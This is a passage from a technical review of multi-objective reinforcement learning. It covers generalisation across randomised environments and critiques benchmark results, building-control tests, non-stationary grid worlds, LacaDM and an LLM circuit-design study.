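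The amount of computing the experiments required may help explain why nobody has repeated them. Teoh and colleagues used more than 1,700 days of computing time and released the raw data so that others would not have to start again. They report that the software is slowed by constantly moving data between the ordinary processors that simulate the environments and the graphics processors that train the networks, and they call for a version that runs entirely on graphics processors. *MO-Playground* (2026) provides multi-objective environments that do this, including versions of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Adding the benchmark's variable masses and friction to them would make it much more practical to train for longer and to test in more than five or six settings per robot.

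## Why the benchmarked agents may have fallen short

Teoh and colleagues offer three explanations for the low scores in their benchmark. Some algorithms compare results from different contexts as if they came from one environment, most rely on linear preference weights, and an agent that can't tell contexts apart may learn misleading averages. They offer these explanations after the fact and don't test them with ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of an algorithm to see how the score changes. They also deliberately leave out problems that affect single-reward agents too, such as training on too wide a range of environments. Those problems have better experimental support and could account for much of the shortfall.

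### Archives that mix contexts

Many MORL algorithms keep an archive of the best policies found so far. When training produces a new policy, the algorithm compares its value vector with those of the stored policies and deletes any policy that another dominates. PGMORL and both versions of MORL/D work this way, while GPI-LS and GPI-PD keep only policies that are best for some linear weighting of the objectives. The archive can guide the search for further policies or supply the final set.

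The comparison is fair in a single environment. Under domain randomisation, however, the program may have evaluated the two policies in different contexts. Suppose there are two policies and two equally common contexts:

| Policy | Easy context | Hard context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10) | (1, 1) | (5.5, 5.5) |
| B | (8, 8) | (4, 4) | (6, 6) |

Once the archive contains A's result of (10, 10), B can't enter it, because (10, 10) dominates both of B's possible results. Yet B is better on average and four times as good in the hard context. Evaluating A again in the hard context doesn't help if the archive keeps the old result. If each evaluation uses one context at random, A has a 97% chance of scoring (10, 10) within five evaluations.

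Teoh and colleagues call the outcome a maximax strategy, because the agent ends up with the policies that have the best results in the most favourable contexts. This can happen even when the contexts are equally difficult, since results from a context with larger rewards will displace results from the others.

One repair is to evaluate every policy in the same sample of contexts and compare the averages. The archive would then keep B but delete A, which is the better policy for a user in the easy context. Keeping both requires comparing the policies context by context. A then has the values (10, 10, 1, 1) and B has (8, 8, 4, 4), so neither dominates the other. But with many contexts, hardly any policy dominates another, so the archive would fill up with mediocre policies. If all results were independent and random, one policy would dominate another with probability 1/4 when each has two values,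 but only about 1/65,000 when each has sixteen (two objectives in eight contexts).

The benchmark scores show little sign that archives did serious harm. The two versions of MORL/D were the most consistent algorithms. CAPQL and Envelope train one network for all weights instead of collecting policies, and they were not generally better. The PSA version of MORL/D also adjusts its weights to spread policies along the front, so misleading comparisons should hurt it more than the plain version, but it scored higher in two domains, about the same in two and lower in one.

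This evidence is indirect, because the algorithms differ in many other ways and MORL/D might have scored higher still with a better archive. A direct test would change only MORL/D's archive, so that it compares policies in the same contexts. PCN may have a related weakness. If it selects past episodes to imitate by their returns, most of them will come from easy contexts. That would fit its low scores, but it is also untested.

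### What linear weights can find in one environment

In the earlier Hopper example, no linear weights could select Jog because its value vector lay in a dent in the front. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such dents disappear if policies may choose their actions at random. Researchers had long believed that the dents were a general obstacle to linear weighting. The proof covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, in a single environment with finitely many states and actions. The value vectors of all such policies form a convex set, so any point on a straight line between two attainable vectors is also attainable. Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal for some linear weights.

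Their running example has two states. At each step, the agent is equally likely to move to either state, whatever it does, and the discount factor is 0.5. In the first state it can choose a reward of (1, 5) or (5, 1), and in the second a reward of (10, 1) or (5, 2). An agent that starts in the first state and never varies its choices has four possible policies:

| Choice in first state | Choice in second state | Value vector |
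|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) |

None of the four deterministic policies dominates another, but the one worth (10, 2.5) lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, so no linear weights select it. A stochastic policy dominates it. If the agent always takes the action worth (10, 1) in the second state, and takes the action worth (1, 5) in the first state with probability 5/12, its value vector is (10, 4.5).

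Linear weights rarely select this random policy in practice, though they can in theory. When the weight on the first objective is above 0.5, the best policy is worth (12.5, 2), and when it is slightly below 0.5, the best policy is worth (6.5, 8). The random policies between them are optimal only at exactly 0.5, where they all tie with a utility of 7.25, so a learning algorithm would pick one arbitrarily. Lu and colleagues designed CAPQL to fix this. It adds a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, so that each weighting has a single best policy, which changes gradually as the weights change.

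Two later results also suggest that linear weighting isn't a serious limitation in a single environment. According to *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), policies that use only the current state can achieve every Pareto-optimal value vector that policies using the whole history can. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers users with non-linear utility over long-run averages. If their utility improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same, they need only a random mixture of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, with no more policies than objectives.

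Dents in the front still matter for agents that learn only fixed choices. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares three methods on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The true front has ten points, and all but the two end points lie in a dent. The first method uses linear utility and the second uses Chebyshev scalarisation (the Tchebycheff method described earlier). Both train a separate agent for each of 11 weightings. The third, Pareto Q-learning, learns many undominated policies at once without weights.

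| Method | Points found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Linear weighting found only the two ends of the front, but these gave it 97% of the hypervolume. In the Four Room maze, it reached a hypervolume of 71, compared with 49 for Chebyshev weighting. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run there because it stores a separate entry for every state and action. Replacing linear weights therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. Shah and Jeewa also saw both weighted methods find good solutions during training and later lose them, which is a reason to repair archives rather than abandon them. Shah and Jeewa tested every agent in its training environment, so their results don't show which method generalises better.

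### Linear weights when the context is hidden

Teoh and colleagues argue that the convexity result carries over to many contexts if the agent ignores the context and maximises its average value across them, because averaging preserves convexity. But they worry that recovering the best front in every context may require policies that depend on history, and that linear weights could miss some of these. The averaging argument fails for policies without memory. Each context's value vectors form a convex set, but the agent has to use the same policy in every context, and a policy that gives the right compromise in one may give a terrible one in another.

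The earlier example with two floors shows this. Averaged over the floors, the Fast gait is worth (5, 2) and the Slow gait (4, 7). Suppose a robot with no memory can't see the floor and picks a gait at random before every hop. On the slippery floor, a fast hop earns nothing and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that picks Fast nine times out of ten averages about (4.7, 2.2). No other memoryless policy dominates this one, but it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, so it is never optimal under linear weights.

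Memory removes the dent because it lets the robot choose a gait at random at the start of each episode and stick to it. If it chooses Fast in three episodes out of four, it averages (4.75, 3.25), which is better on both objectives. The same method can mix any two policies in any proportion, and the mixture's value is the same weighted average of their values for every objective in every context. The value vectors of policies with unlimited memory therefore form a convex set. Similarly, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for a single reward, the set of returns across several environments is convex for history-dependent policies but may not be for stationary ones.

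Dependence on history is therefore not the problem Teoh and colleagues suspected, at least for average values. The benchmarked robots and spacecraft are between the two cases, since they remember two steps. Two steps would be enough in this example, because the robot could repeat its last gait, but they are not guaranteed to be enough in general.

Part of their concern is still justified. In the archive example, A averages (5.5, 5.5) and B averages (6, 6), so B is better for all linear weights and no user would get A, even in the easy context. But a non-linear utility applied to the same averages would also choose B. A is lost because of the averaging over contexts, and linear weights could recover it if the easy context made up more than 60% of the average.

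The scores don't clearly support blaming linear weights. PCN, which takes target returns instead of weights, was usually among the weaker algorithms, and CAPQL, which addresses the trouble with random policies, had very uneven results. The way the benchmark calculates its ratios also limits how much of the shortfall linear weighting could explain. If the specialists used linear weights too, as the GPI-LS specialist in LavaGrid did, they would tend to miss the same kinds of policy as the generalist. Those policies would then be absent from the reference front, so missing them wouldn't lower the generalist's score.

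### Value function interference

Many agents choose actions by estimating a value vector for each action and applying the user's utility function to it. Each estimate is an average of the outcomes that followed the action. If very different outcomes have the same utility, their average can have a different utility. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call this value function interference.

Suppose that a robot's utility in each episode is the lower of its speed and economy scores, and that it can take one of two routes:

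| Route | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average vector | Utility of average vector | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | (8, 2), utility 2 | (2, 8), utility 2 | (5, 5) | 5 | 2 |
| Grass | (4, 4), utility 4 | (4, 4), utility 4 | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

A robot that can't see the floor learns that gravel is worth (5, 5), so it takes the gravel and gets a utility of 2 every time, when it should have taken the grass. Each floor is completely predictable, but the outcome looks random to a robot that doesn't know which floor it is on. For this reason, Teoh and colleagues expect interference to be a particular problem in families of environments.

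Linear utility avoids the problem. With equal weights, gravel has a utility of 5 on both floors, as does its average vector, so the robot rightly prefers gravel. The value-based algorithms in the benchmark used linear utility, so interference can't explain their scores, though it is a risk for algorithms that might replace them.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the concern that linear weights can miss some policies. A non-linear utility may recover these policies, but it also makes the agent vulnerable to interference. Identifying the context would ease this trade-off. A robot that knows the floor can learn (8, 2) and (2, 8) as separate values for gravel, and can tell from either one that grass is better. The agent could also learn the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its average, though this takes more data.

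### How wide the training range should be

Teoh and colleagues recommend adapting remedies from single-reward research and list curricula and context inference among the directions for future work. The studies described here tested such remedies with a single reward, so they don't show whether a MORL agent using them would keep its full range of trade-offs.

All the benchmarked agents trained with domain randomisation over wide, fixed ranges. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (July 2026), Hamed, Naik and colleagues tested how the width of the range affects transfer. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with no randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest range multiplied body mass by 0.85 to 1.15, and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8, with similar changes to damping, motor strength,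 friction and limb length.

One set of tests used values just outside the narrowest training range, such as 0.70 to 0.85 times the normal mass. Agents trained on the two widest ranges, which covered these tests completely, didn't consistently beat agents trained on narrower ones. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, agents trained on the narrowest range did well even though every test was outside it. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each part of the range. They report transfer results only for the best training run of each kind, so a typical run may do worse, but the comparison still shows that covering the test conditions in training doesn't guarantee better results.

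One of their three algorithms was SAC, on which CAPQL and MORL/D are based. The MORL benchmark is also far more varied than their widest range. Its Hopper tests, for example, use torsos from 0.03 to 2.4 times the default mass. An agent trained across such a range may get too little practice with any one kind of robot. Narrowing the range could therefore raise scores even in some of the contexts it excludes. Where narrowing lowers scores, it could lower them more at one end of the front than at the other. For example, if slippery floors mainly affect fast gaits, training without them might not harm slow gaits.

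### Working out the context

Wider training can't help much when different contexts require opposite actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, from February 2026, studies robots whose motor commands sometimes have reversed effects. A policy that compromises between the two cases may fail in both.

The method, DMA\*-SH, learns to identify the context with an encoder, which compresses a short window of recent states, actions and changes of state into eight numbers. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns these numbers into parameters for small modules. The agent uses the same modules in its policy, its value estimates and a model that predicts the next change of state. Only the prediction errors train the encoder and the hypernetwork, so they learn how the contexts differ physically, regardless of the reward.

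The study trained agents in 20 contexts per task, then scored them in those contexts, in new contexts within the training range, and in contexts outside that range. The table gives the combined scores, scaled by each task's range of returns.

| Agent | One policy can serve all contexts | Contexts require different policies |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation alone | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Context given as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
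| DMA\*-SH, which infers the context | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Inferring the context almost doubled the score when the contexts required different policies, but added only 0.05 when one policy could serve them all. The MORL benchmark's changes in mass and friction are closer to the second group, which includes changes in gravity, friction and motor strength, than to reversed motors. Inferring the context would therefore probably help the benchmark's robots only modestly, particularly as they already have a short history to learn from. The gain could still vary with the user's preferences, since knowing what the floor is like helps more under some weightings than others.

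Better context inference is also unlikely to raise the low scores on Super Mario Bros. and LavaGrid, because the agents can already observe what they need to choose good actions.

DMA\*-SH would be fairly easy to combine with MORL. Its encoder uses no rewards or preference weights, so the same encoder could be used for every user and would still work on a robot without reward sensors. But the encoder infers the context from the robot's behaviour, and a robot that moves slowly may never slip enough to reveal how slippery the floor is. This becomes a problem only when the user asks the robot to speed up.

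### Starting narrow and widening gradually

A curriculum avoids having to choose a single width. The agent starts with similar environments and gets more varied ones as it improves. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, describe a method called DORAEMON that widens the range automatically. It solves the problem:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu_{\phi}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi) \ge \alpha$$

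Here $\nu_{\phi}$ is the distribution from which the training program draws contexts, and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy, a measure of its spread. $\mathcal{G}$ is the probability that the current policy, with parameters $\theta$, succeeds in a context drawn from that distribution. The method makes training as varied as possible while keeping the success rate at or above $\alpha$, which was 50% in the experiments. It changes the distribution in small steps and narrows it again if the success rate falls too low. It estimates the effect of each change from episodes the agent has already completed, so it needs no extra episodes.

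DORAEMON did better than fixed, wide randomisation on all six simulated benchmark tasks. Tiboni and colleagues then trained a policy in simulation to push a box with an unknown centre of mass, and tested it on a real robot arm. The simulator varied 17 parameters, including the box's mass and the friction in the arm's joints.

| Training method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm, 30 trials |
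|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed, wide randomisation | 0.02% | 0% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

All ten policies trained with fixed, wide randomisation failed to learn anything useful, and did worse than policies trained on a single version of the task. They did almost as badly in simulation, within the range used for training, so the problem was learning rather than transfer. The benchmark's Humanoid varies even more parameters (30). Its best agents did learn something, with NHGRs above 0.4, so wide randomisation did less harm there, but it may still have limited their performance.

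Using a curriculum in MORL would require a new definition of success. DORAEMON usually counts an episode as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. In the Hopper example, every run of Creep would fail a speed threshold of 7, even though Creep is the right policy for a user who mainly wants economy. The designers could instead set a utility threshold for each weighting. But an overall success rate of 50% could then mean that the slow gaits always succeed and the fast ones always fail, and the program would keep widening the training range anyway. Requiring a minimum success rate for each group of weightings would prevent this, but the hardest group would then delay the widening for all the others. Giving each group its own training range would avoid the delay, but a single network would then learn its fast gaits on a narrower range of floors than its slow ones.

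## Tests in simulated buildings, in changing environments and on new tasks

Outside the benchmark by Teoh and colleagues, only a few studies have tested trade-off policies in environments unlike those used in training. They involve heated buildings, grid worlds with moving objects, unfamiliar robots and electronic circuits. Most don't measure how well an agent could have done in the new environment, and some let the agent keep learning there. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of zero-shot generalisation than they first appear.

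### Heating a building with different walls

*BEAVER* trains agents to heat and cool a simulated commercial building. The agent decides how much heat to supply to each zone, such as a room, or remove from it. It has two objectives, which are to keep every zone near the temperature its occupants want and to spend little on energy. The simulator calculates the temperature $T_i$ of each zone from the heat that flows in and out:

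$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{C_i}\Big(H_i + O_i + S_i + \sum_{j}\frac{T_j - T_i}{R_{ij}}\Big)$$

$C_i$ is the heat needed to warm the zone by one degree. $H_i$ is the heat from the heating system (negative for cooling), $O_i$ is the heat from the occupants and $S_i$ is the heat from the sun. The sum covers heat from neighbouring zones, and from outdoors if the zone has an outer wall. A higher thermal resistance $R_{ij}$ slows this flow.

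The first variation is insulation. A wall's U-factor is the number of watts that pass through each square metre per degree of temperature difference between its two sides, so a low U-factor means good insulation. The experimenters took realistic ranges from the US Department of Energy's reference buildings, such as 0.27 to 2.19 for outer walls. They trained one group of agents in a single building and another with domain randomisation, drawing new U-factors for each episode. The agents couldn't observe the U-factors. All of them used C-MORL, the only algorithm tested, and each result is an average of five runs.

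| Insulation setting | Hypervolume, one building | Hypervolume, varied walls | Sparsity, one building | Sparsity, varied walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.35 | 9.38 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 9.38 | 9.37 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 8.49 | 8.59 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 9.76 | 9.67 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 9.27 | 9.32 | 0.65 | 1.13 |

(Hypervolume is in units of ten million and sparsity in units of 100,000.)

The agents trained in one building had a hypervolume of 8.49 in the third setting and between 9.27 and 9.76 in the others. Training on varied walls barely changed the average hypervolume over the five settings, which rose from 9.25 to 9.27. It may have done some harm, because it increased sparsity in four of the five settings, although the figures differed a lot between runs. Sparsity is the average squared distance between the value vectors of neighbouring policies, so a lower figure means a finer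 choice of trade-offs.

The way C-MORL builds its front may have contributed to this. It trains policies for a few weightings, then extends the front by improving one objective while keeping the others above a set fraction of their earlier returns. With varied walls, the earlier return may have come from a well-insulated building and the new one from a poorly insulated building, which would make the limit too strict. Archives that mix contexts have the same weakness, and it is also untested here.

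*BEAVER* presents the drop in the third setting as a limitation of current MORL methods, but the building may just be harder to heat. Suppose a building has 100 square metres of outer wall and is 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. It loses about 400 watts through the walls at the lowest U-factor in the range, and about 3,300 watts at the highest. Any agent has to replace that heat, so even a perfect one would have a worse front in the building with the higher U-factor. The experimenters didn't train a specialist in each setting, so the best possible front in the third is unknown. The two kinds of training also gave nearly the same result there, as one would expect if the building were the problem.

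Agents may also have had little to learn from varied training. An agent that detects a falling room temperature can turn up the heating without knowing the cause. If the best response to a given temperature is similar in all five buildings, an agent can learn most of what it needs from one of them.

### Moving to another climate

For the second variation, the experimenters trained agents in a warm marine climate and tested them in five others.

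| Climate | Hypervolume (ten millions) | Expected utility (thousands) | Sparsity (100,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm marine (training) | 10.13 | 9.67 | 0.19 |
| Hot humid | 10.00 | 9.58 | 0.19 |
| Warm dry | 9.59 | 9.25 | 0.31 |
| Mixed marine | 8.78 | 8.80 | 0.79 |
| Cool marine | 8.74 | 8.78 | 0.80 |
| Warm humid | 8.59 | 8.71 | 7.24 |

Hypervolume was 15% lower in the worst new climate than in the training climate, and expected utility was 10% lower. Both percentages probably understate the change. At every step, the simulator gives each objective one point per zone and subtracts a penalty for discomfort or cost, and the fixed points make up most of the total. If the maximum total were 11,000, for example, the average penalty would have risen from 1,330 to 2,290, or by 72%.

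Like the insulation test, the climate test lacks a comparison with specialists. Heating costs more in a cold climate whatever the agent does, and without that comparison we can't separate the extra cost from a failure to transfer. The very high sparsity in the warm humid climate looks more like a loss of trade-offs, since it implies that neighbouring policies were typically about 850 points apart, compared with about 140 in the training climate. But a harsher climate could also stretch the whole front, which would widen these gaps even for an ideal agent.

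*BEAVER* treats the climate as hidden and recommends giving agents more information about their context. However, its agents already observe outdoor and ground temperatures and the heat from the sun. They may struggle in new climates because they seldom encountered similar weather in training, which is a problem of extrapolation. Training agents on several climates would test this, but the published comparison uses only one training climate.

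### Buildings with a specialist for comparison

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate specialist for each of 100 simulated houses in Québec and compared these specialists with two kinds of generalist. The generalists trained on a new house every episode, but never on the 100 test houses. One kind also received facts about the house, such as its floor area and year of construction. All the agents had a single reward, for holding a constant temperature, with no penalty for energy use.

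The specialists did clearly best, and the generalists with facts about the house did better than those without. All three usually kept the temperature close to the target, but the generalists failed in a few houses while the specialists did consistently well. The generalists' failures therefore can't be blamed on the buildings. The *BEAVER* scores can't support the same conclusion. The improvement from knowing facts about the house also suggests that *BEAVER*'s agents, which lacked them, could have done somewhat better with them.

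Taboga and colleagues point out that the scale of energy use depends on the building and its equipment, so the same preference weights can produce a policy that saves energy in one building and a policy that wastes it in another. This problem matters more for MORL than for their own experiment. They address it by dividing each part of the reward by a constant based on the building type and on how a standard controller performs. Without this scaling, an occupant who moved house and kept the preference setting at 0.5 would get a different compromise, even from an agent that generalised perfectly.

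Other work on heating has found a larger benefit from varied training. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agents consistently outperformed agents trained without randomisation and came close to well-tuned model predictive control, which plans ahead with a physical model of the building. The method adapts its randomisation during training and scales the reward to the context, so the benefit may not come from the variety alone. Still, these results suggest that *BEAVER*'s result is specific to its buildings or its algorithm.

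### Environments that change while the agent learns

Another line of research lets the agent go on learning after the environment changes. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023), in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, divide the range of preference weights into regions and store one "stepping-stone" policy for each. When a user's weights change by more than a set distance, the agent does two things:

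1. It saves its current policy as the stepping stone for the old region, unless the one already stored there is more robust.
2. It loads the stepping stone nearest to the new weights and continues learning from there.

They tested this in three small grid worlds. In the first, a robot looks for trapped victims while avoiding fire. In the second, a submarine looks for treasure, and in the third, an agent gathers resources while enemies may attack it. The agent had 800 episodes to learn each of nine weightings, and a quarter of the objects moved to random places every 100 episodes. Its score for each weighting was its average reward over the last 50 episodes. The objects had last moved 50 episodes before scoring began, so the agent had already had some practice with that layout.

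Two established algorithms, OLS and TLO, trained until they had a complete set of policies and then used it unchanged. OLS and TLO did best when the objects stayed in place, and the bootstrapping method did almost as well. When the objects moved, bootstrapping did significantly better in all three worlds. OLS and TLO sometimes did worse than an agent that started learning from scratch after every change of weights.

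No policy could have reliably passed a zero-shot test in these environments, so the failure of OLS and TLO shouldn't be read as a failure of zero-shot generalisation. The submarine observes only its own position, so it can't detect that a treasure has moved until it reaches the old spot and finds nothing. The other two agents also detect an object only when they reach its square. These are hidden contexts of the kind described earlier, and the agents had no memory to help infer them, so they could find out where the objects were only through further learning.

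The method's measure of robustness also has a flaw. It divides a policy's average reward by the standard deviation of its rewards and treats higher results as more robust. This makes sense for positive rewards, but in the rescue task both rewards are penalties, so the average is always negative. A policy with an average of −10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −5, while a more erratic policy with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 scores −2. If the agent applies the formula as published, it keeps the erratic policy. The good results on this task are therefore probably due more to starting from a nearby policy than to choosing a robust one.

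*Intrinsically Motivated Hierarchical Policy Learning in Multi-objective Markov Decision Processes* (Abdelfattah, Merrick and Hu, 2023) describes a successor to this method that adds reusable skills. A simulated wheeled robot first learned ten general skills, such as driving forward, turning quickly and backing away from an obstacle. The training program concentrated on the skills whose results were hardest to predict, which produced higher success rates than choosing skills at random. The robot then faced continuous versions of the three grid worlds. In each one, it learned when to use each skill, while the skills stayed fixed.

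Each task had 2,500 training episodes and 2,500 test episodes, and the test used ten weightings. When a quarter of the objects moved every 100 episodes, the new method's rewards were 57% higher than its competitors' in the rescue task, 30% higher in the treasure task and 65% higher in the gathering task. Its hypervolume was about 50% higher. When the objects stayed in place, OLS and TLO again did best. The percentages are hard to interpret because the rewards include penalties, so zero has no special meaning.

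The robot also had far more practice than its competitors. It learned the skills over 100 cycles of 2,500 episodes, or 250,000 in all, 50 times as many as it spent in each task. The skills, learned once, helped in three different tasks, but this doesn't show that the method learns more efficiently overall, unless a designer has many more tasks in which to reuse them.

In both studies, an agent could get a high score by learning quickly after each change. A zero-shot test doesn't allow this, and being able to learn within 50 episodes doesn't help a robot that has to avoid a fire on its first attempt. Learning after a change also requires a source of rewards in the new environment, which many physical robots won't have. However, an agent that can keep learning can cope with changes that earlier training could not have prepared it for, such as a treasure that moves out of sight.

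### LacaDM and policies for new tasks

In December 2025, Yan, Yin and Jin published *LacaDM*, which describes a diffusion model that they say generates policies for previously unseen environments. To collect training data, they ran the algorithm PCN on four tasks and recorded how its policies improved. They represent this improvement as the removal of noise. Given a new task, the model starts with a random policy and refines it step by step. A second network infers hidden variables from the policy's recent history, and these variables guide each step. Yan and colleagues intend them to represent the causes of change in the environment.

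The four training tasks were Minecart, Super Mario, a robot arm called Reacher, and a mirrored version of Deep Sea Treasure. The 16 test tasks included several walking robots, a water reservoir and a highway. LacaDM had the highest hypervolume on 11 of them, but its lead over the next best method was below 1% on eight of those 11 and never more than 2.2%. The table shows its largest and smallest leads, its largest deficit, and the result on Deep Sea Treasure.

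| Test task | LacaDM | Best other method | PCN | LacaDM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 56,700 | 55,500 | 54,200 | +2.2% |
| LunarLander | 823 million | 822 million | 815 million | +0.1% |
| Four Room | 26.0 | 27.2 | 22.5 | −4.4% |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 350 | 352 | 302 | −0.6% |

The published significance tests don't show whether such small leads are real. The *p*-values are below 0.001 even for tasks where another method did better, so they can't all be evidence that LacaDM outperformed the closest competing method. On Breakable Bottles, one of the 11 tasks on which LacaDM did best, the *p*-value was 0.1.

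LacaDM had trained on a mirror image of Deep Sea Treasure, so that task is not a clean test of performance on unseen tasks. But the overlap doesn't explain LacaDM's success, because it came second on that task. The other 15 tasks have no such obvious counterpart in the training data.

How much LacaDM learned in the test tasks is a more serious uncertainty. LacaDM had a higher hypervolume than PCN on all 16 tasks, and nearly twice as high on the highway task, even though PCN was the source of its training data and could itself learn in the test tasks. That would be very surprising if LacaDM had no experience of them. The paper plots utility against a number of steps, which it calls training steps in one place and solving steps in another. These must be learning steps for the competing reinforcement learning algorithms, but they could be denoising steps for LacaDM. Consistent with this, one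 of the paper's experiments uses 1,500 denoising steps, and LacaDM's utility on the robot tasks levels off after about 1,500 steps. But the paper also describes LacaDM as a model that continuously learns and adapts to new tasks. The results can't count as zero-shot until the amount of experience LacaDM had in the test tasks is known.

Removing the network that infers the hidden variables reduced hypervolume by 16% to 61% on the four tasks where Yan and colleagues tried it. On three of these, the model without the network did worse than every competitor. The network is clearly essential, but these results don't prove that it discovers causes. It may just be the main way information about the new task reaches the model, in which case any network that supplied this information might have worked.

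In a cross-task test, Yang and colleagues trained their model on recordings from five of six simulated robot tasks, then gave it 1,000 training updates on data from the sixth. They repeated this with each task left out in turn. The adapted model did better than its own zero-shot version and better than the same network trained from scratch with the same number of updates. It also did better than MODULI, the diffusion planner described earlier, under the same conditions.

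As with LacaDM, the tasks overlap: two of the six use the Hopper, one with two objectives and the other with three. When either of these was the new task, the model had already trained on the same robot, so only the objectives were new. The other four are better tests of unfamiliar dynamics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated what the model learned about trade-offs from what it learned about robot movement in general. A model trained on the same recordings without preference weights might adapt to a new robot just as quickly.

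In their tests of new preferences on familiar robots, by contrast, 1,000 further updates changed the hypervolume in the missing regions by between −3% and +4%, so the model could already serve most of those preferences without more training.

### Circuit design with language models

In October 2026, *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* described language models that write circuit designs from plain-English specifications. Each specification serves as an environment. A good circuit uses little power, has a short delay and takes up little area, but improving one of these often worsens another.

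The model proposes circuits one at a time. Before each attempt, it receives its earlier circuits with their measured power, delay and area. A circuit that fails its functional test earns no reward. One that passes earns 1 point plus the hypervolume it adds to the circuits already found, up to a maximum of 3. Repeating an earlier circuit adds no hypervolume, so the reward encourages different trade-offs.

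The score, relative hypervolume, is a variation on NHGR. Training a specialist language model for every specification would be impractical, so the researchers pooled the circuits from all methods and trials and used the best of them as the reference front. They placed the reference point at the worst values in the whole pool rather than on the front, so circuits at the ends of the front usually still count towards the score, unlike in NHGR.

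The two main baselines were the unmodified model and a model trained on a single score that combines power, delay and area. Another baseline used the same step-by-step training as the new method, but with a single combined score as the reward for each circuit. The researchers repeated the experiment with two different base models.

| Base model | Method | After 1 circuit | After 10 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
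| VeriReason-3B | Unmodified | 13.1% | 19.1% |
| | Single score | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| | Step by step, single score | 17.2% | 21.6% |
| | Step by step, hypervolume | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| CodeV-R1-Distil-7B | Unmodified | 23.1% | 38.4% |
| | Single score | 23.5% | 37.8% |
| | Step by step, single score | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| | Step by step, hypervolume | 26.7% | 43.2% |

With the first base model, the new method scored 13.3 percentage points higher than the unmodified model and 14.4 higher than the one trained on a single score. With the second, the corresponding gains were only 4.8 and 5.4 points. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but they are wide. The interval for the 13.3-point gain, for example, runs from 2.1 to 24.8 points. The intervals account for variation between specifications and trials, but not between training runs.

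The comparison with the other step-by-step method is more informative because only the reward differs. The hypervolume reward added about 11 points with both base models, partly because models rewarded with a single score tended to submit the same circuit repeatedly. Penalising repeats made this less common, but a gap remained, so the hypervolume reward did more than discourage repetition.

Each method had 30 trials, so if each of the ten rounds added one circuit, a set of ten was compared with the best of at least 1,500. The low percentages therefore don't mean that poor generalisation made the models miss most of the available trade-offs. When the researchers rebuilt the pooled front without the new method's circuits, the new method still came first, with a median score of 19.4% against 10.3% for both main baselines on the first base model. They used medians because the front's hypervolume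 was close to zero for some specifications, which made a few of the ratios very large.

Pooling all 30 trials for each method made the results less favourable to the new method. The second base model did about as well unmodified as it did with the new method. The training seems to have helped that model find good trade-offs in fewer attempts, but not to find many that it couldn't find before.

The separation between training and test specifications matters most for generalisation. The researchers trained models with the new method on 78 problems from the VeriReason collection, chosen because circuits with a smaller area tended to have a longer delay. They tested on 45 of the 50 specifications in a separate benchmark, RTLLM v2. The two sets have different sources, but standard components such as counters and adders are likely to appear in many collections, and the paper describes no search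 for duplicates or near-duplicates. The base models had also already trained on circuit code, and the paper reports no check of whether that code included the test circuits.

Such overlap would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods, because all the methods start from the same base models. It would greatly weaken a claim that the models can find trade-offs for unfamiliar circuits. The paper also gives no scores for the 78 training problems, so readers cannot tell how much performance, if any, the models lost on the new specifications.

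## Single-reward agents, robots and choosing the trade-off after training

Teoh and colleagues argue that having several policies with different trade-offs is useful even to a user who only wants a robot to move forward. The best way to move forward differs from floor to floor, and the user can pick the policy that suits the floor, whereas an agent trained on a single reward has only one behaviour. As evidence, they report an experiment in which MORL agents beat a single-reward agent on the reward that agent was trained on. This result has several possible causes, and only some of them involve keeping the rewards separate.

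### Beating SAC on its own reward

The single-reward agent used the algorithm SAC and trained on the Hopper's usual reward, which combines forward speed $v_x$, a control-cost term $c$ and a bonus $h$ for not falling:

$$f = 1.5\,v_x + 0.001\,c + h$$

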